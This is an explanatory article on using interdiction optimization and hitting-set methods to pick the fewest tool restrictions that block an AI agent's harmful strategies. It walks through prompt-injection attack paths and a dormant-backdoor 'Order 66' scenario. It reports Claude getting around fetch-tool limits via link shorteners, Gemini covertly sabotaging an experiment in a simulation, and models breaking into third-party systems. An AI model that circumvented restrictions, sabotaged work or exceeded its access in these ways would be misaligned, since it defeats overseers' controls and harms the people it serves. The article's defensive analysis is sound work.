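# Choosing the fewest restrictions that block harmful AI agent strategies

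## Tools, restrictions and harmful strategies

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A tool is an operation that software carries out for the model, such as reading a file, sending a message or running a program. Companies use agents to answer mail, write code and handle bills, but the tools agents need for this work also let them leak a document or pay the wrong person. Whoever deploys the agent (the defender, from here on) can remove some of its tools. Each removal prevents some harm but usually also some useful work, so the defender wants to be safe while removing as few tools as possible.

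Interdiction optimization is the branch of mathematics that deals with such choices. It looks for a small set of elements whose removal from a system keeps an adversary from its goal, even when the adversary sees the removals and changes its plan. Its classic applications are to physical systems, such as roads, bridges and supply lines. Applying it to AI agents takes some groundwork, because it is not obvious what the elements are, what it means to remove one, or whether there is an adversary.

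### How an agent acts

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The scaffolding does all the acting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lays out the cycle:

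1. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments.
3. If the reply is a request, the application runs the operation.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation, sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

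"The model never runs anything on its own," according to the guide. A defender can therefore block an action without changing what the model outputs. For example, if the application does not run a request to send mail, no mail is sent.

(There is a wrinkle. For a few tools, among them web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's application normally receives the call and its result together, after the fact. The developer can still switch such a tool off or change its settings, but has no chance to inspect each call first.)

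A small example will serve throughout. An office agent works for a company and has seven tools:

| Tool | What one call does |
|---|---|
| read_mail | returns messages from the company's inbox |
| fetch_web | returns the content of a web page |
| read_files | returns documents from the company's disk |
| send_mail | sends a message to any address |
| post_web | publishes text on a website |
| run_code | runs a program that the agent has written |
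| pay_invoice | transfers money to a supplier |

Some of these tools are also channels, routes by which information enters or leaves the agent. Outsiders can write the content that read_mail and fetch_web return, so both are incoming channels. Information leaves through send_mail and post_web.

### What the defender can take away

The bluntest restriction removes a whole tool, which is appealing because the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of email: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email."

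A finer restriction leaves the tool in place and limits the values that its arguments may take. Web fetching shows why anyone would want this, and also how hard it is to get right. A fetch tool looks like a purely incoming channel, but the address it requests travels outward, and an attacker can have the agent write private data into that address. The software developer Simon Willison has followed Anthropic's defences against this trick. One of them, which Willison (2025) describes, is a setting that lists the domains the tool may contact. He calls it a much stronger mechanism than the default rules, provided none of the listed domains can itself carry data out, and he thinks that proviso is tricky to satisfy. Another rule limits the tool to exact addresses that the user typed or that the companion search tool returned. In July 2026 Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole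 in it. Nor does it always take an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. (The office example ignores this complication and counts fetch_web as incoming only.)

When agents keep getting around a rule about a tool's arguments, the defender can block the channel entirely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations after those cases.

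The last thing to take away is credentials, the keys or tokens that tools present to the services behind them. A credential often gives access to far more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues of one repository, which takes two read-only tools. With a common type of access token, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work on all of the user's repositories. Replacing that token with one that can only read the single repository takes away nearly all of this access without removing any tools from the list.

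Where the defender enforces a restriction matters as much as what it covers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places, ordered here from nearest the model to nearest the resource. A guard next to the model can check the name and arguments of each request, and the software that runs the agent's loop can also take earlier steps into account. A wrapper around an individual tool can check its arguments, a gateway in front of the tool servers can check which objects a call touches, and a sandbox can limit the files, network connections and processes available to a program. Finally, the service itself, such as a mail server or bank, applies its own rules. A check near the model has the most information about the task, but a call can bypass it by taking another route. A check near the resource is harder to bypass, but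 often receives only a valid credential. A sandbox can stop a command that wipes a disk, as Surapani and colleagues point out, but it cannot determine whether the user's task called for a particular email.

"Remove send_mail" can mean different things. If the defender deletes the tool from the list but leaves the mail password where run_code can read it, a ten-line program can still log in to the mail server and send the message. The removal works only if the defender also withholds the password or blocks the network connection. Instructing the agent not to send mail is weaker still. Surapani and colleagues do not count this as enforcement, because a model follows instructions only with some probability.

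In practice, several organisations share this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns checks before each tool call to agent developers, approval gates for out-of-scope actions to deployers, and isolated environments to cloud platforms. Treating them all as one defender is a simplification that can hide gaps, because each party may assume that another has closed the channel.

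### Harmful strategies and their support

A harmful strategy is a sequence of actions, or a plan that branches depending on the results of earlier actions, that ends in an outcome the defender wants to prevent. Its support is the set of tools and channels it needs.

Suppose a stranger sends the company a message with hidden text asking for the salary list. The office agent reads the message, opens the file and mails it back. The support of this strategy is {read_mail, read_files, send_mail}, and removing any one of these tools makes the strategy fail. The support does not depend on the wording of the message or the choice of file, so a short list of supports can represent a very large number of attacks.

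This example shows most of what makes agents hard to secure. Reading files and sending emails are both normal for an office agent, and the danger comes from being able to do both. Surapani and colleagues use this pair to argue that checking single calls is not enough, because neither operation is forbidden on its own. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, which security writers call the "lethal trifecta".

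Harmful strategies have three quite different origins.

**An outsider plants instructions.** *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in external content, such as a web page or an email, which later becomes part of the model's input. The attack works because that input mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). *CounterSteer* (2026) distinguishes two aims that an attacker may have. The first is to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choosing. Removing tools that the task does not need helps with this. For example, an agent that only sorts mail does not need pay_invoice, and without that tool it cannot carry out a planted payment request. The second aim is to change an argument in a tool call that the task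 requires, such as the account number on a genuine invoice. Removing unneeded tools does not prevent this, because the agent still needs the tool being misused.

**The agent pursues a goal of its own.** The evidence for this comes mostly from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in fictional workplaces and looked for sabotage and similar failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works in an AI laboratory. Its message history records that it objected to an experiment and that the project lead then restricted its right to post in a discussion channel. In the transcript described most fully, the model secretly replaced an input file so that the experiment ran but did nothing. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs; ten of the other eleven models never did. The researchers tuned the scenario to produce such failures,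 so these results are weak evidence of how often an agent in a real office would do this. The sabotage required write access to files, which the restriction on posting left in place.

**The agent errs** and causes harm that nobody intended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted the files.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which models broke into systems that belonged to third parties. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet. It can be hard to tell whether such behaviour is error or misconduct, but the defender clearly failed to block the internet access that the instructions said was absent.

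NIST's notice divides the risks differently, into attacks through adversarial data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that still do harm. It has no separate class for plain error, but NIST's summary of the notice refers to models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs", which is broad enough to include error.

The origin of a harmful strategy matters when choosing restrictions because it changes the support, the set of tools the strategy needs. An agent that leaks the salary list for reasons of its own needs only {read_files, send_mail}, and so does one that attaches the wrong document by mistake. A stranger who wants the list also needs the agent to have read_mail, so that it receives the stranger's instructions. Removing read_mail therefore stops the stranger but doesn't prevent the other two leaks. A defender who worries only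 about prompt injection can rely on guarding the incoming channels, but one who distrusts the model itself cannot.

### Least privilege and blocking

Security engineers have a much older rule for deciding what to take away. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is the principle of least privilege, and it is standard advice for agents too. The defender starts from the task, works out what it needs and withholds the rest. (*PRISM* (2026) does this by experiment, removing tools and observing whether the task still succeeds.)

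Blocking differs from that exercise, though people often treat the two as the same. The defender starts with a list of the harmful strategies and removes as little as possible while ensuring that each strategy loses at least one element of its support.

If the office agent's only job is to answer customers' questions by mail from the documents on the company's disk, it needs read_mail, read_files and send_mail. Least privilege removes the other four tools: fetch_web, post_web, run_code and pay_invoice. The stranger can still get the salary list, because the support of that strategy is exactly the set of tools the job requires. If this leak is the only harm the defender cares about, blocking removes just one tool, either read_mail, read_files or send_mail, so the two methods have no removal in common. Removing any one of these three tools stops the leak but also makes the job impossible.

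Neither result is a mistake. Least privilege ensures that the agent holds nothing it doesn't need, which limits the damage from threats nobody has thought of but doesn't guarantee that any particular harm is prevented. Blocking does guarantee this, but only for the harms on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder give the best reason to be wary of blocking. They wrote that preventing all unauthorised use is "a negative kind of requirement", and that showing a system meets it requires having anticipated every possible threat. They also preferred rules that grant access to rules that exclude it, because a mistake in a list of permissions soon comes to light when somebody cannot do their work, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions allows access that should be denied, and normal use may never reveal it.

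This is a strong argument for applying least privilege first, but a weaker one for stopping there, because companies ask agents to do many kinds of work. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a set of permissions large enough for all of a general-purpose agent's tasks will often exceed what any single task requires. Suppose the office agent also looks up suppliers on the web, publishes notices, reconciles accounts with small programs and pays the bills. Then all seven tools have a use, and least privilege removes none of them if the defender applies it once for the whole deployment. (Granting tools afresh for each task does better, but the defender must then work out what each task needs.) All the harmful strategies remain available, six of them in the version of the example that the rest of the analysis uses, and the defender has to give up something useful to stop them.

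Removing a tool that one harmful strategy needs may only divert the agent, or whoever is steering it, to another strategy. Without send_mail, for example, the agent can still publish the salary list with post_web. Some tools also matter more to the company, which would notice a week without read_mail but might not notice a week without post_web. The defender therefore has to determine which removals stop every harmful strategy, and how much they would disrupt the company.

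## Sets of restrictions that block every harmful strategy

With all seven tools, the office agent can use six harmful strategies. Each starts with instructions that an outsider planted in something the agent reads.

| What the planted text makes the agent do | Support |
|---|---|
| A web page has it mail out a private file | {fetch_web, read_files, send_mail} |
| A web page has it publish a private file | {fetch_web, read_files, post_web} |
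| An email has it mail out a private file | {read_mail, read_files, send_mail} |
| An email has it run a harmful program | {read_mail, run_code} |
| A web page has it run a harmful program | {fetch_web, run_code} |
| An email has it pay a false invoice | {read_mail, pay_invoice} |

A blocking set is a set of restrictions that removes at least one element from the support of every harmful strategy. If the supports are S₁, S₂, …, Sₘ, then a set B is blocking when B ∩ Sᵢ is non-empty for every i. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Equivalently, B is blocking if no support consists entirely of tools that remain available.

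If one support contains another, the defender can ignore the larger one, because any removal that hits the smaller support hits the larger one too. (No support in the table contains another, so all six matter.)

### Minimal and minimum

No single removal can block all six strategies. The supports {fetch_web, run_code} and {read_mail, pay_invoice} have no tool in common, so the defender needs at least one removal for each. A blocking set of two tools must therefore take exactly one from each pair, which leaves four candidates:

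- {fetch_web, read_mail} hits all six supports.
- {fetch_web, pay_invoice} misses two strategies that start with an email, the leak and the harmful program.
- {run_code, read_mail} misses both leaks that start with a web page.
- {run_code, pay_invoice} misses all three leaks.

{read_mail, fetch_web} is the only blocking set of size two. It works because every strategy on the list needs at least one of the two incoming channels, and the set closes both. It would not block a leak that the agent started for its own reasons.

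A blocking set is *minimal* if every removal in it is necessary, so that restoring any one tool reopens some strategy. It is *minimum* if no other blocking set is smaller. Every minimum set is minimal, but many minimal sets are not minimum. The office agent has six minimal blocking sets:

- {read_mail, fetch_web}
- {read_mail, read_files, run_code}
- {read_files, run_code, pay_invoice}
- {read_mail, send_mail, post_web, run_code}
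- {fetch_web, send_mail, run_code, pay_invoice}
- {send_mail, post_web, run_code, pay_invoice}

Finding a minimal set is easy. The defender can remove every tool, then go through them one at a time, restoring each unless its return would reopen a harmful strategy. The result depends on the order. If the defender starts with read_mail, fetch_web and read_files, all three come back and the other four tools have to stay out. None of those four can be restored on its own, although a different choice of just two removals would have blocked every strategy. Finding a minimum set, one with the fewest possible removals, is much harder in general. The defender may not even want a minimum set, since a company might rather lose four tools it seldom uses than its incoming mail.

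A set of restrictions must block every harmful strategy, because a stranger needs only one that still works. For example, removing read_mail and read_files blocks five of the six strategies (83%), but a stranger can still put up a web page that has the agent run a program.

*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) measured the gap between blocking most attacks and closing every path an attack could use. Fifteen models each wrote manifests for 114 real tools, declaring what each tool may read and where its output may go. The manifests blocked 89% of the test attacks on average, but those from nine of the models left at least one path by which confidential data could get out.

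If M sources of confidential data each have a wrong policy with probability p, independently of one another, the chance of at least one open path is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at 8%, the share of attacks blocked stays near 92% however many tools there are, but the chance of an open path rises from 22% with three sources to over 99% with sixty. Real errors are not independent, because a model that is lax about one source tends to be lax about others. Karunanithi estimates that sixty sources behave more like five independent decisions, which lowers the 99% to about 35%, still about four times the 8% of individual attacks that get through. The study did not model whether an attacker would find an open path, so these figures are not probabilities of theft.

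### Breaking one of three capabilities

Many developers already use a small hitting-set argument without calling it that. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent can leak its user's data to a stranger if it can read private data, takes in text that outsiders may have written, and can send information out. The trifecta can be treated as a support, and removing any one of its three elements breaks the strategy. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out.

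But several tools can provide the same capability. To stop the office agent from communicating externally, the defender has to remove both send_mail and post_web. A single tool package can also supply the entire trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for connecting agents to the site. It let an agent read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and create pull requests that could leak the private data.

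Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a human should at least approve its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with a spam message designed to make an email assistant leak data. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), run it in a test environment without sensitive data (dropping B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a human has checked the draft (dropping C). Dropping A or C this way restricts a tool without removing it. Meta says that the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes, and that a user who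 approves warnings without reading them can defeat it.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, whereas property C also includes changing state. Posting as simonw (2025) in a discussion of that article, he then objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without access to private data.

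"Drop any one of three" is a correct rule if every harmful strategy needs all three properties, but dropping B does not stop a strategy that needs only A and C. In the office, dropping A means removing read_mail and fetch_web, which is the minimum blocking set. Dropping C means removing send_mail, post_web, run_code and pay_invoice, which also blocks everything. The effect of dropping B depends on how B is defined. If B means private documents, dropping it removes only read_files, and the strategies that run a program or pay an invoice remain possible. If B also covers the payment system and the machine that runs code as sensitive systems, which Meta's wording permits, then run_code and pay_invoice are removed as well and all six strategies fail. The inbox is arguably private data too, but blocking the strategies doesn't require removing read_mail as well. The rule can therefore be safe or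 unsafe for the same agent, depending on what the developer includes in B, and writing out the supports shows which it is.

### Strategies as paths through a graph

For a real agent, the list of supports can be too long to write out, but a graph can store it more compactly. Each vertex is a state of affairs, such as "the agent has read the planted email", and each edge is a step from one state to another. A harmful strategy is then a path from the start, s, to the harmful outcome, t. For example, Jha, Sheyner and Wing's *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* gives a graph whose size grows only in proportion to the number of different steps, n, but whose paths use all 2ⁿ combinations of those steps.

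An ordinary cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from s to t. It is the right model when the defender can remove each edge separately. This is true of a fleet of agents if an administrator can close the message link between any two of them and leave the other links open. It is also true of a guard that takes the agent's history into account. For instance, Meta's rule lets an agent browse the web and later open internal systems in the same session, provided it loses the ability to communicate before opening them. The rule removes the "send" step in one state and keeps it in another.

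Removing a tool outright is different because it removes every step that uses the tool, so choosing which tools to remove is a label cut problem in which the tools are the labels. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) defines this problem on a graph where every edge has a label and different edges may share one. The task is to find the smallest set of labels such that removing all edges with those labels disconnects s from t. In the weighted version, each label has a weight, and the task is to find the set with the lowest total weight. If no two edges share a label, the problem is the ordinary minimum cut.

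The office agent's three leaks show how a label cut differs from an ordinary cut. From the start, fetch_web leads to a state where the agent has read the planted page, and read_mail leads to one where it has read the planted email. In either state, read_files gives it the private file, and sending or publishing the file completes the leak. The label read_files is on one edge of each route, so a label cut needs only that label. An ordinary cut must contain at least two edges because the two routes have no edge in common.

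A defender who computes an ordinary cut and removes the tools on its edges will block every path, since removing those tools removes at least the edges in the cut, but may remove more tools than necessary. For the leaks, one smallest cut consists of the two edges that leave the start, so the company would lose read_mail and fetch_web when removing read_files alone would block every leak. The advantage of ordinary cuts is that fast algorithms can find the smallest one, whereas the smallest label cut is hard even to approximate.

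The idea of a label cut comes from network security. In the early 2000s, teams of security testers drew attack graphs by hand. In 2002, Jha and colleagues automated this with a model checker, a program that explores the states a formal model can reach and reports any that violate a stated property. In their small example, an intruder outside a firewall wants administrator rights on a database machine and can use four kinds of attack. One of these, remote login, is also a legitimate action for regular users, as sending mail is for an office agent. With two more machines and four more kinds of attack, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

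They labelled each edge with the attack it uses and called a set of attacks "critical" if the intruder cannot reach the goal without them. They then showed that a set is critical exactly when it shares at least one attack with every complete path, which makes it a hitting set. In the small example, three of the four attacks are indispensable, so removing any one of those three secures the machine. Without the fourth, an overflow in the remote-access service, the intruder can still reach the goal, but the intrusion detection system will detect the intrusion.

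Da Silva, de Sousa Filho and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming*, credit this work with proposing the label cut problem. They also describe the problem's use in measuring how well a communication network stays connected when one cause can disable several links at once. In a Wi-Fi network, for example, an attacker who adds strong noise on one frequency disables every link that uses it, so the frequencies act as labels.

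Jha and colleagues also distinguished attacks from the measures a defender can take against them, and this distinction carries over to agents. One measure may disable several attacks. Their method first finds a small set of attacks to remove, then a small set of measures that removes them. These two steps are convenient but can miss the best answer. Suppose the office software has a read-only switch that disables send_mail, post_web, run_code and pay_invoice together. A defender who looks for the fewest tools to block would choose read_mail and fetch_web, and would have to change two settings. Turning on the read-only switch would block all six strategies with one change. Defenders should therefore put the settings they can change into the supports, and count those settings.

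### Steps with several preconditions

A path is a sequence, but the preconditions of a harmful step often have no fixed order. To send out the salary list on a stranger's behalf, the agent needs the stranger's instructions and the file, and it can get them in either order. To represent this, a graph of states needs a separate state for each combination of preconditions met so far, up to 2ᵏ states for k preconditions.

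An AND/OR graph avoids this with two kinds of node. An OR node is true when any of its inputs is true, and an AND node is true only when all of them are. The leak is an AND node with three inputs: planted instructions, the private file, and a way to send the file out. The node for planted instructions is an OR of read_mail and fetch_web, and the node for sending the file out is an OR of send_mail and post_web.

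Multiplying these numbers gives 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 supports for the leak, one more than the table has. The extra one is {read_mail, read_files, post_web}, in which an email instructs the agent to publish the file. Someone listing strategies by hand can easily miss one like this. The two-tool answer still blocks it, but {fetch_web, send_mail, run_code, pay_invoice} does not, although it blocks everything in the table.

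Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses an equivalent structure, a directed hypergraph, in which each rule produces its effects only when all its preconditions are present. Checking a restriction starts from the tools that remain. Every rule whose preconditions are all present fires and adds its effects, and this repeats until nothing new appears. The restriction blocks the harmful outcome if that outcome is not in the final set. This check is quick even for large systems, but choosing a blocking set is hard. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) defines the smallest sets of capabilities from which a forbidden one is reachable, and these correspond to the supports.

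Spera's main theorem shows that two agents that are each unable to cause a certain harm may be able to cause it together, because each meets one of the two preconditions the harm requires. Suppose one office agent reads the company's mail and files but cannot send anything out, while another sends mail but cannot access the files. Each passes inspection on its own, but if they can exchange messages, together they hold {read_mail, read_files, send_mail}. The proof is short, as Spera acknowledges, and security engineers have known for decades that privileges combine in this way. The defender therefore has to look for supports across all the agents that can communicate, rather than within each agent separately.

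Joint preconditions are common in ordinary tool use. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks. The sequences come from everyday tasks rather than attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often harmful strategies have joint preconditions.

Standard cut algorithms do not carry over to AND/OR graphs. In an ordinary graph, an edge into "leak" means that its starting point alone is enough to cause the leak. If the defender draws the leak's three preconditions as ordinary edges, a cut has to sever all three, even though the leak needs all of them and severing one would be enough. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) looks for the lowest-weight set of plant components whose loss disrupts a given target, which is a minimum-weight cut in an AND/OR graph. (There the attacker removes the components,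 but the mathematics is the same.) A companion piece, *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), explains that the usual flow-based algorithms may fail to capture the logic of such graphs, and uses a general-purpose logic solver instead.

### Cuts that a defender can enforce

The most ambitious use of cut sets for AI agents so far is Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In his scenario, many agents carry the same dormant malicious rule. A later message activates it, and the agents destroy data on a large scale. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after the Star Wars command that turns a trusted army against those it protected.

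Six conditions must hold whichever way this happens. A malicious rule is present, it survives until someone needs it, something triggers it, the agent has the authority to act, an important target is within reach of that authority, and recovery fails. The scenario also needs a way to reach many agents, and Matsuoka distinguishes three:

| Route | What it needs besides the six conditions |
|---|---|
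| Planted before release | a compromised release that many agents install, and a broadcast trigger |
| Planted after release | poisoned shared memory or configuration, and a broadcast trigger |
| Worm | agents that pass the infection on to each other |

Each row, together with the six conditions, is a support, so the minimal cut sets are the minimal hitting sets of the three supports. Removing any one of the six conditions blocks all three. A defender who cannot remove any of them has to close all three routes, and there are two minimal ways to do so. One is to stop both the trigger broadcasts and the spread between agents. The other is to secure releases, shared memory and the links between agents. Doing only part of either is not enough. For example, scanning every release for hidden rules leaves the other two routes open.

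The six single removals are the smallest sets, so they look equally good by size alone. But Matsuoka points out that "not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable." Ensuring that no malicious rule is present, or that nothing will ever trigger one, requires judging the content of model weights, memories and messages, and no known method does this reliably. Removing authority is easier to enforce, because software outside the model can refuse to delete a file without knowing why the agent asked. This is reliable only if every route to the action passes through the external check. External software can also keep backups that no agent can alter, although these only keep the damage from lasting and do not prevent the first deletion. A defender may therefore do better with two enforceable removals than with one that cannot be enforced.

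Matsuoka ran no experiments, and he found no public record, up to early August 2026, of an attack that completed the whole chain. The cut sets are derived from the model, so they are only as reliable as its list of conditions. He proposes testing the model by making one external barrier absolute, then having people attack the system to see whether a capable agent can rebuild the missing ability from its other tools. If it can, the model is missing a path.

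Zhang's algorithm can easily account for enforceability through "forbidden labels", which no solution may use. The defender can mark a tool as forbidden if nobody can reliably remove it or if the company refuses to give it up. If the office agent has to keep reading mail, read_mail becomes a forbidden label, which rules out the two-tool blocking set. The smallest blocking set is then {read_files, run_code, pay_invoice}. If the agent also has to pay invoices, neither tool in the harmful strategy {read_mail, pay_invoice} can be removed, so no blocking set exists. The company must then narrow one of the two tools, for example by limiting payments to suppliers it already knows, or accept that a stranger's email can cost it money.

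## The agent's reply to a restriction as a two-player game

If a company removes only send_mail after a leak, the next planted email can still get the agent to leak data through post_web. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) model cyberattacks as plans. They call a defender who blocks only past attacks "myopic" and think most cyber-defence works this way. They want the defender to work out what the attacker would do next before choosing a restriction.

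Agents can be good at finding substitutes. In one *PRISM* experiment, an assistant had to find a failed software release in the logs, and it searched them through a terminal in 31% of its runs with all tools available. When the experimenters removed the terminal, it read copies of the logs from cloud storage and still finished the job. That was harmless, but the same flexibility serves a harmful goal just as well. Anthropic has reported Claude working around restrictions to reach data.

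A blocking set prevents the agent from switching to another harmful strategy, because it leaves none open. But every blocking set may cost the company too much, and an office that must keep both reading mail and paying invoices has no blocking set. In either case some harmful strategies stay open, and the damage depends on which one the agent takes, so the defender needs a model of how the agent chooses.

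### The defender moves first

The usual model is a Stackelberg game, which the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) gives the standard definition: a leader commits to an action, and a follower observes it and chooses its best response, the action that best serves its own goal given what the leader did. In a simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Here the defender leads by setting the restrictions, and the agent, or whoever is steering it, follows.

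To judge a restriction, the defender has to solve the agent's planning problem under that restriction. Choosing restrictions is therefore a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem nested inside another.

Military planners met such problems long ago. Černý, Iyengar and Kroer (2025), in *Contested Route Planning*, recall the repeated Allied bombing of the bridge on the River Kwai and Ukraine's 2022 strikes on the Antonivskyi Bridge as cases where losing one link can paralyse an army's logistics. Operations researchers were publishing methods for cutting supply networks by 1970. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, studied an adversary who crosses a network by the shortest path while an interdictor tries to make that path as long as possible:

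max over x ∈ X of [ min over y ∈ Y of Σₖ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) yₖ ]

- k runs over the links of the network.
- xₖ is 1 if the interdictor attacks link k and 0 otherwise. X contains every choice of links that the interdictor's budget allows.
- yₖ is 1 if the adversary's path uses link k and 0 otherwise. Y contains every path from the start to the goal.
- cₖ is the normal length of link k, and dₖ is the length that an attack adds to it.

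For a fixed x, the inner minimum is the length of the adversary's shortest path after the attacks have lengthened some links. The outer maximum is over x, and the solution is the x for which that shortest path is longest.

Suppose a stranger trying to leak the file through the office agent needs 1 unit of effort to send the agent instructions by email or 4 by web page, 1 to have the agent read the file, and 1 to get the file out by email or 2 by publishing it. The easiest leak takes 3 units. The company can require manual approval for one tool, which adds 5 units to any leak that uses the tool because the stranger has to trick the approver.

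If the company chooses read_mail, the stranger switches to a web page and pays 6. If it chooses send_mail, the agent publishes the file and the stranger pays 4. Reading the file has no substitute, so an approval there raises the cost to 8, the most that one approval can achieve. (On fetch_web or post_web it achieves nothing, because the cheapest leak uses neither.)

*PRISM* models access to an agent's tools as a similar game. The defender chooses which tools to grant, and the attacker chooses one of them as an entry point. The attacker can then reach any granted tool that a chain of outputs and inputs connects to the entry point. The defender minimises the "blast radius", the largest share of high-risk tools that the attacker can reach from any entry point. The blast radius averaged 15.9% when the method included this game. Without it, the average was 27.3%, and the agent completed about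 as many tasks (77.8% against 78.2%). Anticipating the attacker's choice therefore cut the blast radius by about two-fifths. But these figures measure how far an attacker could get in a graph of the tools, not the damage an attack would cause.

### From paths to plans

A step in a harmful strategy may require several conditions to hold at once, which a path represents poorly. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) keeps the Stackelberg game but makes the follower a planner. The planner starts from a set of facts that are initially true. Each action has preconditions, a cost, and effects that make facts true or false. Each goal has a value, and the planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises the value of the goals it reaches minus the cost of the actions.

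The defender's restrictions (called mitigations) can delete actions from this planning problem or facts from its initial state. For an agent, taking send_mail off the tool list deletes an action, while moving the mail password to where run_code cannot read it deletes a fact.

Vorobeychik and Pritchard write the defender's problem, which they call the plan interdiction problem, as

max over S ⊆ M of [ V(S; π(S)) − c(S) ]

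M is the set of available restrictions, and S is the subset the defender imposes. π(S) is the attacker's best plan once S is in force. V is the value of the outcome to the defender, normally negative because it measures harm, and c(S) is the total cost of the restrictions in S.

The optimal set of restrictions may not be a blocking set. Vorobeychik and Pritchard give the example of an attacker who can target a database or a website. The best interdiction leaves a low-stakes target open because closing every route would cost more than the remaining attack. In the office example, suppose the company has removed read_files and run_code, which stops the leaks and the harmful programs and leaves only the false invoice. If the bank caps payments so that a false invoice does harm of 2, and paying bills by hand would cost the company 5, then under the formula the company should keep pay_invoice and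 accept occasional fraud.

Giving harm more weight moves the best choice of restrictions back towards blocking. If every harm outweighs the work lost to all the restrictions together, and the attacker would use any harmful strategy left open, then the optimum is the blocking set that loses the least work, provided a blocking set exists. Plan interdiction thus includes the blocking problem as an extreme case, but it requires the defender to measure harm and lost work on one scale, which many companies will find harder than listing things that must never happen.

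### Unreachable or only expensive

A blocking set makes a harm unreachable. In Israeli and Wood's formula, attacking a link adds dₖ to its length, which only makes the harm harder to reach unless dₖ is so large that the attack amounts to removing the link.

A restriction can stop a rational planner without making its goal unreachable, because the planner does nothing if its lowest-cost plan costs more than the goal is worth. In the leak example, a stranger who values the salary list at 7 gives up when read_files needs approval, since the leak then costs 8. If read_mail needs approval instead, the leak costs 6 and the stranger goes ahead. The defender has to know the stranger's valuation to tell these cases apart, whereas making the leak unreachable works however much the stranger values the list.

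The cost of a failed attempt also matters. Letchford and Vorobeychik consider an action that costs C, succeeds with probability P and can be retried without limit. The attacker needs 1/P attempts on average, so the expected cost is C/P. A filter that stops 90% of planted emails multiplies the expected cost of getting one through by ten, and a filter that stops 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Even a hundredfold increase may not deter an attacker whose script sends emails all night, because each email costs almost nothing. If the defender removes the tool, P is zero and retrying can't succeed.

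Delay can still be useful if somebody can use the added time to notice and step in. Letchford and Vorobeychik cite a model in which the interdictor tries to make a nuclear-weapons project take as long as possible. For an AI agent, a person or a monitor has to be watching while the agent takes the extra steps.

### How a restriction can increase the harm

Removing options never helps a perfectly rational agent. Let F be the set of plans available to the agent and u(p) the value it places on plan p. A restriction reduces F to a subset F′. The best plan in F′ is also in F, so the maximum of u over F′ cannot exceed the maximum over F.

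If the defender loses exactly what the agent gains, this also proves that a restriction never increases the harm. (It is enough that the two rank the plans identically, with more valuable plans always doing more harm.) Once the rankings differ, the proof has nothing to say about harm. Take an agent with three plans:

- Plan 1 is worth 10 to the agent and does harm of 5.
- Plan 2 is worth 8 and does harm of 50.
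- Plan 3 is worth 3 and does no harm.

| Blocked | Agent's best remaining plan | Value to the agent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | plan 1 | 10 | 5 |
| plan 1 | plan 2 | 8 | 50 |
| plan 2 | plan 1 | 10 | 5 |
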